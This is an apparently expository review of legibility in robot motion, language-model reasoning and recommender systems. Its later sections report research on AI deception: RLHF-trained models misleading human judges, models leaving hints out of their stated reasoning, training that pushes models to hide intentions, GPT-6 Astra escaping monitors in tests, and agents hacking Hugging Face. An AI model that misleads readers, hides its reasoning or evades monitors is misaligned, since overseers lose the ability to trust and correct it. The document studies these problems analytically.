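| Goal-based | 0.08 s | 0.09 | 4.62 |

With Social Momentum, the person and the robot settled how to pass each other more than a second and a half before they drew level. They settled it only 0.08 seconds before when the robot signalled its destination, and 0.28 seconds before when it signalled nothing. That difference isn't statistically significant, so signalling the destination did no better than signalling nothing, and it may have done worse. People also changed speed less abruptly with all three passing-side strategies than with the other two.

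### Why signalling the destination failed

The hallway had only two ends, so people could tell where the robot was going when it drove towards them. Because the efficient path to the far end already revealed the destination, the extra reward added nothing useful.

Making a robot's destination obvious could still do harm. Suppose, using invented distances, that a robot is midway along a hallway, 2 metres from each end, and can move 0.3 metres in the next second. If it drives straight ahead, it will be 0.6 metres closer to its destination than to the other end. If it moves diagonally to make room for someone, the difference is only about 0.42 metres, so the diagonal is weaker evidence of where it is going. A planner designed to make the destination obvious will therefore keep the robot in the middle of the hallway, where the person is walking. The difference is the same for a diagonal to the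 left or right, so the planner's goal also doesn't lead it to show her which side the robot will take, which is what she needs to know.

Participants complained that this robot "took the same path I was moving". They found it more mentally demanding and frustrating than the two adaptive strategies, and thought it more likely to bump into them. Walker (2025) warns in *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* that outside the laboratory a poor attempt at transparency can be worse than none, and that findings rarely carry over exactly to new situations. Here a method that had worked for cups on a table failed in a corridor. The mathematics was much the same, but the list of possible intentions no longer matched what the person was trying to work out.

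A readable signal can also be unwelcome. The fixed and dynamic passing-side strategies settled encounters about equally early, yet people rated the fixed one as less competent and more uncomfortable. With the fixed strategy, the robot showed clearly which side it was taking, but half the time this would have been the side the person wanted. One participant said that it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

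The passing-side robots do not seem to have done well just by keeping to the side that people usually take. Pairs passed on that side in 69% of all encounters, but they did so most often when the robot signalled no side and the person chose, in 81% of encounters with the goal-based strategy and 76% with no legibility term. Both of those strategies did badly. The fixed strategy, which picked sides at random, matched the usual side only about half the time and still settled encounters nearly a second earlier than the robot with no legibility term.

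### Did people understand the robot better?

After each trial, participants rated the statement "I was quickly and accurately able to tell where the robot wants to go", which Goyal and colleagues had included to measure perceived legibility. The ratings did not differ significantly between the five strategies. The researchers turned to the timing measure only afterwards, as an exploratory analysis, so its results are weaker evidence than a planned analysis would give. However, the ranking stayed the same when they varied the threshold between 0.6 and 1 metre.

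The wording may partly explain this. In a hallway with two ends, "where the robot wants to go" sounds like its destination, which everybody could tell under every strategy. Asking which side the robot would pass on might have produced different answers. Such ratings can also follow behaviour only loosely. In the tea study, legibility ratings also did not differ significantly between the legible and predictable paths, even though people acted sooner on the legible one.

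The timing measure also has a weakness, because it measures distance rather than what people believed. If a robot pulls over early, the predicted gap widens even if the person doesn't see it move. The robot's own movement can't fully explain the results, since people did more than three quarters of the avoiding under every strategy. But people can also steer round a robot because it has left more room on one side, without inferring anything about its intentions. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that making way and signalling clearly are hard to separate, especially for the two adaptive strategies. The hallway results show that certain movements make encounters go more smoothly, but not that they do so by helping people infer the robot's intentions, as the theory of legibility claims.

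### Walking while distracted

People in real corridors are often looking at their phones. The observer model in these robots can allow for this by lowering the parameter that corresponds to β in inverse planning. To the modelled observer, all the possible intents then look about equally likely whatever the robot does, so legible movement should help distracted people less. Goyal and colleagues expected it to help them more in practice. They reasoned that an attentive walker can help avoid a collision even when the robot is hard to read, but a distracted one would depend more on clear signals.

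The researchers recruited another 45 people, who listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone as they walked. The robot used Social Momentum, the dynamic passing-side strategy or no legibility term. The researchers compared the results with those of the first group and found no evidence that distraction changed the effect of any strategy on any measure they tested this way, so the results did not support their hypothesis.

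Legible movement still helped distracted people. They settled encounters 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the dynamic strategy and 0.81 seconds with no legibility term. They also changed speed less abruptly with Social Momentum than with no legibility term, but rated all three robots about the same.

All three times are longer than in the first group, which is odd if distraction makes coordination harder. Distracted people walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11, but this explains only a small part of the difference. The two groups were also different people, which makes any comparison between them less certain. The distraction was probably mild, since participants rated the mental demand at 8.6 on a 21-point scale, up from 4.1, and 91% of them answered every question about the passage correctly. They seem to have had enough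 attention left for the robot, which moved at only a third of their speed.

### Correcting a robot's mistakes

Legible motion could also help someone supervising a robot see a mistake coming and stop it earlier. If the robot learns from her corrections, they also affect how it behaves later. Learning software commonly treats an intervention as a sign that the robot was about to go wrong, and the absence of one as approval.

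Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Participants could take hold of the arm and guide it to the right place if they thought it was going wrong. Each person watched 64 placements. Without help, a competent arm would have succeeded in 75% of them and an incompetent arm in 25%. The arm's movement was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading. When misleading, the arm first headed for a hole it wasn't going to use. Each of the six combinations of competence and movement had ten participants. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, it followed a script, and everyone received the full payment.

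| | Incompetent arm | Competent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes that people failed to correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Correct placements that people interrupted | 2.0% | 9.8% |

Wang and colleagues had predicted the reverse, expecting people to trust a competent robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness does not seem to explain the result, even though the incompetent arm needed 48 corrections and the competent one only 16. People missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, when they should have been more tired.

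Legibility made no clear difference to how early or how accurately people intervened. With the competent arm, the first correction came after an average of 13.6 seconds when the motion was legible and 13.5 seconds when it was predictable. By then, the arm had covered about 85% of its path. With the incompetent arm, people waited until it had covered about 95%. Legible motion helps most early in a movement, but most of these people waited until almost any path would have revealed the goal. In half of the planned mistakes, the arm was going to miss the holes and put the shape down near the right one, which a wide swing at the start could not have signaled. With so few people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

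The only effect of legibility that Wang and colleagues report is a possible drawback. Designers of learning software often assume that a person who pushes harder is correcting the robot more precisely. When an incompetent arm moved predictably, effort and precision were weakly correlated, at 0.18, but when the same arm moved legibly, the correlation was 0.01. The researchers conclude that designers who want precise corrections might prefer predictable motion for a robot that makes many mistakes. The result is weak support for that conclusion. It is the only significant one among 11 comparisons, and its p-value of 0.0075 would not be significant after the usual adjustment for that many. The analysis also treats every correction as independent, although each person supplied dozens of them.

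### The costs, and whether people get used to them

Legible motion usually takes a longer path, and sometimes more time. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, a robot arm's legible movements reduced people's effort by 27%, but the task took longer. A path that is clear to one person can also be less clear to others. *Legibot* cites research on restaurant robots in which a path designed for one observer helped her infer the robot's goal, but could make the goal harder for other people in the room to infer.

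People's comfort around a robot seems to depend less on whether its movement is readable than on whether it stays out of the space where they are working. Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, had 40 students who had never worked with a robot screw nuts onto bolts while an arm picked up blocks from the same table. The arm moved straight to each block for half of the students, while for the other half it first lined up with the block's column, which was meant to show where it was going. Over 12 rounds, this made no significant difference to their comfort (p = 0.57). They were much more comfortable when the arm stayed out of the area where their hands were. The researchers designed the legible path by hand and did not test whether anyone could read it, so the result may mean only that lining up with a column is a weak signal.

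These experiments covered a narrow range of people and situations. Most participants were students or other members of a university, and their average age in the first hallway study was 22, though the tea study recruited people aged 18 to 61 from the local community. The robot's possible intentions were few and easy to see: four cups, two sides of a hallway or four coloured holes. In a kitchen, a person may not know what the options are, and the hallway experiments showed what happens when a robot's designers pick the wrong ones.

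The encounters were also short. Someone who works with a robot every day might come to expect its wide reaches, which would then stop seeming odd and might become predictable in the technical sense too. Dragan and colleagues raised this possibility in the tea study and left it for later work. The closest evidence is Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment on familiarisation. According to *A survey of robot learning from demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), they showed example videos to 50 people online, who afterwards still couldn't reliably identify the robot's movements, especially complex ones. That experiment did not test exaggerated, legible reaches, and watching a few videos gives people much less experience of a robot than working beside it for months.

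## Can a system be easy to read and still be misread?

A legible movement leads people to the right conclusion only if the robot's planner computes it using the robot's true goal. An observer can't see which goal the planner used in the legibility formula. If the planner used the wrong cup, the path will be just as easy to read, but the observer will infer the wrong goal.

### Movement aimed at a false goal

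Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, studied how a robot could hide its goal through movement alone. Their longer paper, *Deceptive robot motion* (2015), gives the objective. Leaving out the weights for time, it is the objective for legible motion with a decoy in place of the true goal:

maximise ∫ P(decoy goal | path up to time t) dt

In the earlier example with two cups, the robot swings its hand wide to show that it is reaching for cup B, which makes the hand's path about 3% longer. If the robot is actually reaching for A, the same swing makes the path about 15% longer, because the hand has to come back across the table. The observer sees the same evidence and reasons equally well in both cases, so she can't protect herself by thinking harder about the swing. She might be able to if she knew that the robot had a reason to mislead her.

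The researchers asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot on a screen. The six people exaggerated the dot's movement towards a decoy in 67% of cases, switched between goals in 14%, and kept the dot's goal ambiguous for as long as possible in about 5%. A planner can also produce ambiguous paths by minimising the difference between the probabilities of the two goals.

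In an online test with 313 people, exaggerating towards a decoy fooled viewers most, followed by the ambiguous path and then switching. The ambiguous path ran straight up the middle, yet a surprising number of viewers were very confident that the dot was "clearly" heading for one side. In a test with 120 people and a real robot arm, the deceptive path also misled people significantly more than the direct one. Some of them explained that the arm's first movement would have been inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle. Legible motion relies on this same inference, which here led them to the wrong answer.

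Deception became less effective with repetition. The researchers showed 51 people six movements each, asked them to guess the goal halfway through, and then let them see where the dot went. The decoy path fooled everyone the first time, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth movement, the decoy path had lost much of its effect. If a robot always signals the wrong one of two goals, anyone who has noticed can pick the other.

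A robot can avoid this by sometimes signalling its true goal. In a simple game where one side wins whatever the other loses, the robot's best strategy is to signal truthfully at random half the time, so that its signals carry no information. A robot that started with a decoy and then mixed true and false signals fooled people more often over the six rounds than robots using either of the other strategies. People seem to have kept believing it because it was sometimes honest.

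People don't always recognise deception even after it has worked. In a game where 12 people tried to grab a bottle before a robot did, five thought the robot hadn't deceived them intentionally, and three of those five assumed its arm had to move that way. On average, participants trusted the robot less afterwards and rated it a better opponent, but a group this small can't show much about how intention affects trust. For robots that aren't meant to deceive, designers can also use the model to check whether an ordinary path is misleading by accident.

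### One plan, two observers

Planning software can hide goals in longer tasks as well. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) treats legibility and hiding as opposite settings of the same problem. A planner can choose actions that help an observer work out the goal, or actions that leave at least k goals possible after her last observation. The second kind of plan is called k-ambiguous.

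Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, combine the two in one plan. In their example, a truck has to deliver two packages from factories A and B, which have two packages each, so there are six possible pairs. A friendly observer can find out which factory each package came from, but not which of that factory's packages it is. A hostile observer can't tell any of the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friendly observer is left with four possible pairs. If it takes both from A, she is left with only one, while the hostile observer still has all six.

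Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by

goal difference = (goals the enemy considers possible − goals the friend considers possible) ÷ (n − 1)

where n is the number of candidate goals. Taking both packages from A scores (6 − 1) ÷ 5 = 1, the highest possible score, and taking one from each scores (6 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.4. The truck can do this only because it knows what each observer can detect and because they detect different things. If both had the same information, whatever informed the friend would also inform the enemy. Even when they differ, the truck may have to be less clear to its friend to keep its enemy guessing.

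An enemy who has a copy of the planning software can infer the goal more reliably than this score suggests. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that she can run the software with each candidate goal and see which one produces the behaviour she observed. The planner can counter this by choosing its decoys at random. Under certain assumptions, even an observer with unlimited computing power then has at most a 1 in k chance of identifying the true goal. Legibility therefore also depends on what the observer knows about how the system chose its behaviour.

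### Readable, persuasive and faithful text

Someone watching a robot arm finds out whether she read it correctly when the gripper closes on a cup, but someone who asks a language model for advice may never find out. He has only text to go on, which includes the answer, perhaps a plan, and in some systems a chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

Suppose a man asks a chatbot which of two used cars to buy, and mentions that his brother likes the hatchback. The chatbot compares fuel, insurance and repairs, and recommends the hatchback, but it would have recommended the saloon if he hadn't mentioned his brother. The answer is readable because he can follow it, and persuasive if he buys the hatchback. But it isn't faithful, because the stated reasons aren't the ones that produced the recommendation. A page of reasoning full of false starts in two languages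 could be faithful even if hardly anyone could follow it.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) separate readability from faithfulness in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They use "legibility" to mean whether a person can follow the text, which is narrower than its meaning in robotics. By their definition, reasoning can be perfectly legible even if it is confused or reveals nothing about the answer. They also measure coverage, which is whether the text contains every step a reader would need to reach the answer. They don't try to measure faithfulness, because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text.

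Two papers from 2024 show how training can separate these properties. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a smaller model, the verifier, could check. In some runs they rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted (the helpful version), and in others for wrong solutions that it accepted (the misleading version). They then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution so that it got better at catching errors. As training went on, people working under a time limit became better at checking the helpful version's solutions but worse at catching errors in the misleading version's. The helpful version solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, so here too greater readability came with lower accuracy.

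Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens without such a check. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people limited time to judge answers to reading and programming tasks. After this training, the model's answers convinced people more often but were not correct more often, and people accepted more of the wrong ones. Nobody had instructed the model to mislead people. As in the robot's decoy objective, its reward depended on what the reader believed, so a wrong answer that looked right received the same reward as a correct one.

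Prover-verifier training avoids this because the trainers know the correct answers and build them into the reward. It is harder to apply to questions whose answers nobody can check, where a readable explanation would be most useful.

Researchers have since found that training can also distort the chain of thought. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites research showing that penalising certain content in a model's reasoning pressures the model to hide bad intentions instead of changing its behaviour. The reasoning may then look better but be less useful as evidence.

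### Does the reasoning mention what changed the answer?

Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, but they can plant a reason for an answer and check whether it appears in the model's written reasoning. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should include that influence.

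Chen and colleagues ran this experiment in 2025 on two models that write out long reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions on subjects from the humanities to graduate-level science, and six kinds of hint. Five kinds added text to the question, and the sixth only reordered the options. The five that added text changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases. For these cases, the table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, according to two methods of classification.

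| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then a panel of models |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
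| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint. The keyword method counts any mention of what the professor believes as an acknowledgement, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The models apparently mentioned the professor almost every time, but in nearly half the cases they did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. Someone who reads that a model "considered" an expert's view therefore still doesn't know whether that view determined the answer.

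Acknowledgement rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale by the judge's count, and larger models didn't reliably score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, the model may have changed in the meantime, and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful reasoning models are in general, or even how faithful one model is.

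The experiment may also wrongly count some cases as unfaithful. Young counts every switch to the suggested answer as caused by the hint, but on hard questions a model might switch for another reason and have no influence from the hint to acknowledge. But a model that does mention the hint may still misreport the rest of its reasoning.

Users often see only the final answer, which is much less informative. With a rough keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. He concludes that the models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. This may be too strong, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't see the hint mentioned.

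### Reasoning that a model cannot do without

Some researchers reply that written reasoning doesn't have to be faithful in every detail to be useful. Most people can multiply 6 by 7 in their heads and write down any explanation afterwards, but they need paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers. Emmons and colleagues argue that language models are similar. On an easy task, the chain of thought may be a justification added after the fact. On a sufficiently hard task, the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, so they have to contain much of the reasoning that produces it. If a harmful action takes that much planning, someone who reads the chain of thought has a chance to stop it.

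This is why the hint experiments are only partial evidence against written reasoning. A model can adopt a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the professor in writing.

Emmons and colleagues tested five models on difficult problems, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science. They used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to grade the readability and coverage of every model's reasoning, but only on problems that the models had solved. Its own reasoning scored 99.8% for readability and 99.4% for coverage. The lowest scores were 97.3% and 95.3%, both for Qwen3 235B. To check for bias, the researchers repeated the grading with Gemini 2.5 Flash, also one of the five, and got similar results.

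These scores show that the text usually contained enough reasoning to reach the answer, but not that the model reached it that way. A correct proof copied from a textbook would also score well. The models also had no reason to hide anything, and Emmons and colleagues say their measure can't replace tests on models that deliberately evade monitoring. Earlier experiments they cite provide more direct support, since models in those experiments struggled to avoid detection when a task forced them to reason in writing.

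Davies and Bearman cite a case from outside the laboratory to show what monitoring could offer. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been running. However, this is the company's own judgement about something that didn't happen.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

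The argument from necessity holds only for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there may be fewer of these as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. It escaped its monitors in some tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so.

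OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. OpenAI found no evidence that the model conceals reasoning inside ordinary text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument from necessity. However, Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's more detailed report on the model, which describes the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought as "greatly expanded".

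The evidence that Astra behaves better is also hard to separate from its loss of monitorability. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. If the flagging system relied partly on the chain of thought, it could have missed some misbehaviour because Astra's reasoning revealed less, which would account for some of the drop.

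The model's design may be part of the explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which process information through the same layers several times, so they can do more computation before writing a word. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune they were worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Google DeepMind has also described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, but maintains that the model's reasoning is still readable and informative.

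Davies and Bearman propose measuring directly whether the reasoning is still useful. One monitor is given only the model's actions, another is also given its chain of thought, and the difference in how much harmful behaviour they catch measures how much the chain of thought helps. Unlike a readability score, this comparison would show whether fluent reasoning had stopped helping to detect harm. It is one of five indicators they want developers to publish, along with measures of readability, faithfulness, detection, and outside access to the reasoning and the model's design. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had between them reported on all five, but none had reported the full set.

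## Do people change their behaviour so that recommender systems read them correctly?

A recommender system chooses what to show each person next, such as songs on Spotify, videos on TikTok or films on Netflix. It infers her tastes mostly from what she has played, skipped and liked before. Designers usually assume that her response to a song depends only on the song. Researchers call a user naive if she fits this assumption, responding to each item only according to how much she enjoys it now. A strategic user also considers how her response will change what the system shows her later. She need not be trying to deceive the system. For example, she might skip a song she likes to help the app infer her tastes correctly.

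### An experiment with a music player

Strategic behaviour is hard to detect on a real platform. A thumbs-up looks the same whether a listener gives it because she enjoyed the song or because she wants more of the genre, and the songs she hears depend on what she pressed earlier. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, avoided these problems by building their own music player and giving people different beliefs about how it worked.

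A naive user doesn't think about the algorithm, so her behaviour can't depend on how she believes it works or whether she expects it to recommend anything to her later. If changing either belief alone changes what people do, at least some of them aren't naive.

The researchers recruited 750 people through an online panel. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extreme, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs, or jump ahead within them.

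At the start, half of the participants read that the study was about what music people in general like. The other half read that it was testing an algorithm for music discovery, which would learn their preferences from how they interacted with the songs and then recommend some for them to judge. For the first session, everyone was told to behave as they would on Spotify or a similar service.

Before the second session, the researchers divided people again, this time into thirds. One third got no new information, another read that the algorithm would now give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and the last read that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. Combined with the two descriptions of the study, this made six groups (a 3-by-2 design). In every group the player picked songs at random, regardless of what people did, so the groups differed only in what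 people believed.

The table shows how each belief changed behaviour in the second session.

| | Believing that likes matter (compared with no information) | Believing that listening time matters (compared with no information) | Expecting recommendations (compared with not expecting them) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs liked or disliked | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer | 3.6 more |
| Skips within five seconds | No clear change | No clear change | 3.0 more |
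| Clicks to pause, go back or jump within a song | No clear change | No clear change | 6.9 more |
| Average listening time per song | No clear change | No clear change | About a fifth shorter |
| Variation in listening time between songs | Slightly less (p = 0.06) | Slightly more (p = 0.06) | Less |

A sentence or two of instructions nearly doubled how often people used the like and dislike buttons. People who read that likes matter liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who read that listening time matters. The paper's summary puts the ratio at 1.9, but these averages give about 1.8.

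The results for listening time are less clear. People who use listening time to signal their preferences should stay longer with songs they want more of and leave the others sooner, so their listening times should vary more. Listening times did vary slightly more among people who read that listening time matters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

People who expected recommendations got through the songs faster and clicked more. Cen and colleagues interpret this as people trying to train the algorithm, giving up some enjoyment of the music to provide more feedback. That would be the same kind of sacrifice as a robot's longer path to the cup.

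### Were they just following instructions?

One objection is that participants in experiments often guess what the researchers want and supply it, which psychologists call a demand effect. If an obliging participant reads on the screen that an algorithm uses likes, she will press "like" more often, even if she would never think of doing so at home.

Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations changed their behaviour on all five measures, though nothing in the description of the study asked them to. Each person also saw only one description, so they couldn't tell what the researchers were comparing. This makes simple obedience an unlikely explanation, but people who think they are trying out a tool for discovering music might also sample a few seconds of everything, as they would in a record shop, without considering what the algorithm will learn. An analysis in the paper's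 appendix fits this reading, because people who expected recommendations liked or disliked more songs in total but not a significantly higher share of them. They mostly seem to have pressed the buttons more because they heard more songs. The information about likes, by contrast, clearly changed the share as well.

A better reply is that people who read that listening time matters used fewer likes and dislikes than people who got no information, although their instructions never mentioned likes. Apparently, people normally press "like" partly because they assume it counts, and do it less when they think something else counts more. Obedience could still explain some of the drop, since a person concentrating on when to skip may forget about the other buttons. The researchers also cite the change in how much listening time varied among people who read about likes. They call this change significant,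 but their main analysis gives p = 0.06.

Their last reply is that the effects differed by age, which they argue a demand effect would be unlikely to produce. When they expected recommendations, people under 35 mainly skipped more, while older people mainly used the buttons more. This is their weakest reply. Only the difference in skips was significant (p = 0.03), and it was one of many comparisons. The researchers had planned to divide people at 25 but raised the cutoff to 35 because they had too few younger participants. Young and old people might also differ in how they try to please an experimenter.

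Cen and colleagues found no significant sign that information about how the algorithm works had more effect on people who expected recommendations. This doesn't fit well with the theory that users are strategic, because a strategic user cares how the algorithm works in order to get better recommendations. People who thought the study was only about general tastes changed their use of likes about as much as people who expected something in return. The study could have missed a moderate difference, and the researchers suggest that people may have brought habits with them from real platforms. But perhaps many participants were simply being helpful, and made their behaviour easier to interpret once they learned how somebody was going to interpret it. They would still have been trying to be legible, but not strategically, in the sense of planning for a better feed.

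At least a few people rated songs with future recommendations in mind. One participant wrote afterwards that they had given a thumbs-up to a song they hated by the punk band Blink-182, because they wanted to hear similar bands. Frequent users of music services, who presumably care more about good recommendations, liked or disliked 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more among infrequent users (p = 0.03).

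The experiment is good evidence that people respond differently to the same songs depending on how they think a system will interpret their responses, but weaker evidence that they do this to improve their own recommendations. It also can't show how many people changed their behaviour, because nobody knows how each person would have behaved with other instructions. The prospect of recommendations seems to have made active people more active without having the same effect on the rest. The share who liked or disliked more than 20 songs rose from 6% to 17%, but the share who did so for at most one song stayed at about 15%.

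### What people say they do on real platforms

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. The researchers judged that about 47% clearly described adapting their behaviour to influence later recommendations, while 28% described no such behaviour. The remaining answers were unclear.

Some participants said they hold back a thumbs-up from a song they like because they don't want a feed full of similar artists. Others let a mediocre song play because they love the artist's other work. Several use private browsing to look something up without affecting their recommendations, or keep separate accounts, for example to open YouTube links that friends send. One participant worried about letting a friend with different tastes search for music on their phone.

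Private browsing and separate accounts often make a person easier for a recommender system to read, though they can look like hiding. If someone plays a friend's favourite music in a private window, she keeps misleading evidence out of her own user model. Other people want to be harder to read. One YouTube user described liking videos they didn't enjoy, disliking ones they did, and leaving the room while something played, in order to be "purposefully unpredictable". An engineer who knows only that a user is acting strategically can't tell whether that user's clicks are more or less informative than a naive user's.

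The figure of 47% is rough. The question gave two examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to remember or imagine similar ones. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The researchers also say their participants may not represent the general population.

People may also be unaware that they change their behaviour. When asked whether they had interacted with songs differently from one session to the next, 53% of participants said that they probably or definitely had. The others also used more likes when they read that likes matter and fewer when they read that listening time matters, and the differences between the two groups were not significant. Questionnaires could therefore miss habitual strategic behaviour, as well as exaggerate deliberate strategic behaviour.

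### Theories about the feed

To adapt to an algorithm, people need some idea of how it works. Platforms tell them little, so people develop informal explanations of why the system shows them what it does, which researchers call folk theories. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms about this between December 2022 and April 2023. Most used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, or Xiaohongshu, an app for sharing pictures and videos, and 25 of them were aged 18 to 25.

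One participant believed that after she rejected a topic, the platform showed her slightly less of it to test whether she noticed, so she had to keep rejecting it. Another swiped past posts instead of marking them "Not interested", because she thought that if many people marked a post that way, it might not reach the people who needed it. A third stayed away from an app for a while to let the recommendations "cool down".

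A user's folk theory plays the same role as a robot's observer model, and like HERB's, it can be useful even if its details are wrong. For example, a user can have no idea how a platform weighs her swipes and still correctly expect that swiping past cat videos will bring her fewer of them.

Engineers traditionally distinguish explicit feedback, such as a rating, from implicit feedback, such as a click or a pause, which people are assumed to give without thinking. Li and colleagues found that people often give implicit feedback on purpose. To influence their feeds, 20 of the 34 participants ignored or swiped past posts, 19 started new searches, 14 clicked on posts, and 12 stopped using an app or switched to another. One talked aloud, apparently believing that the platform was listening. Only two mentioned liking posts for this purpose, although likes were the main tool in the music-player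 experiment. Swiping may have been more common than liking because it is already part of using Douyin and takes no extra effort.

Many of them wanted more variety and used searches and skips to get it, sometimes acting against their own tastes. Li and colleagues describe a design student who quickly skips videos she would normally enjoy, hoping to get something different. A system that treats a skip as dislike will misread her, just as the app misread the listener who wanted a playlist of her favourite songs.

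Their attempts also had unwanted results. One participant searched for exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals for exams, which she didn't believe in and which made her anxious. Another had searched many times for the volleyball anime *Haikyuu!!*. When she moved on to a different series and searched for that, the app kept showing her *Haikyuu!!*. Her old searches were still a large part of the evidence about her, and a few new ones may not have outweighed them.

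### How common is it?

Not everyone thinks strategic users matter much. In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) describe both users and content providers as self-interested, but they consider providers more strategic and focus on them when discussing strategic behaviour. This is plausible, because a musician's income may depend on how an algorithm ranks her songs, while a listener who gets a dull recommendation can just skip it.

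Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata surveyed 100 people in the United States for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), and 92 believed that their interactions affect their own recommendations. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) includes a survey of 591 people about TikTok and Netflix. It cites the music-player experiment as its starting point, but it isn't a replication because it relies on self-reports. The table compares the answers from both surveys with the earlier figure.

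| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Adapting to an algorithm in some way they described | 47% |
| Fedorova and colleagues | Having ever interacted with something to get more of it | 68% |
| Fedorova and colleagues | Having ever avoided something to get less of it | 62% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | Using thumbs-up or thumbs-down to steer recommendations | 53% on TikTok, 54% on Netflix |
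| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | Scrolling past unwanted items faster, or changing how they treat other items | 51% on TikTok, 31% on Netflix |

In all three surveys, about half of users or more reported doing something of this kind. But the respondents came from paid online panels and may know more about algorithms than most people. The questions were also broad enough that someone who had avoided clicking on a shoe advertisement only once would count as having avoided something to get less of it. And people scroll quickly past things they don't want to see whether or not they are thinking about the algorithm, so some who weren't thinking about it probably ticked that answer too.

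These results don't necessarily contradict Boutilier and colleagues. Most users could be strategic now and then and still be much less strategic than video creators. It also matters whether one counts users or responses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an app's users try to steer it, but each does so with only one video in a hundred. Then only one response in 200 is strategic, and a designer could reasonably ignore those responses. The surveys measure something like the share of users. The music-player experiment suggests that the share of responses could be much larger than in this example, since beliefs about the algorithm changed the number of likes so much. But its participants had just read a description of the algorithm, which people rarely get on real platforms.

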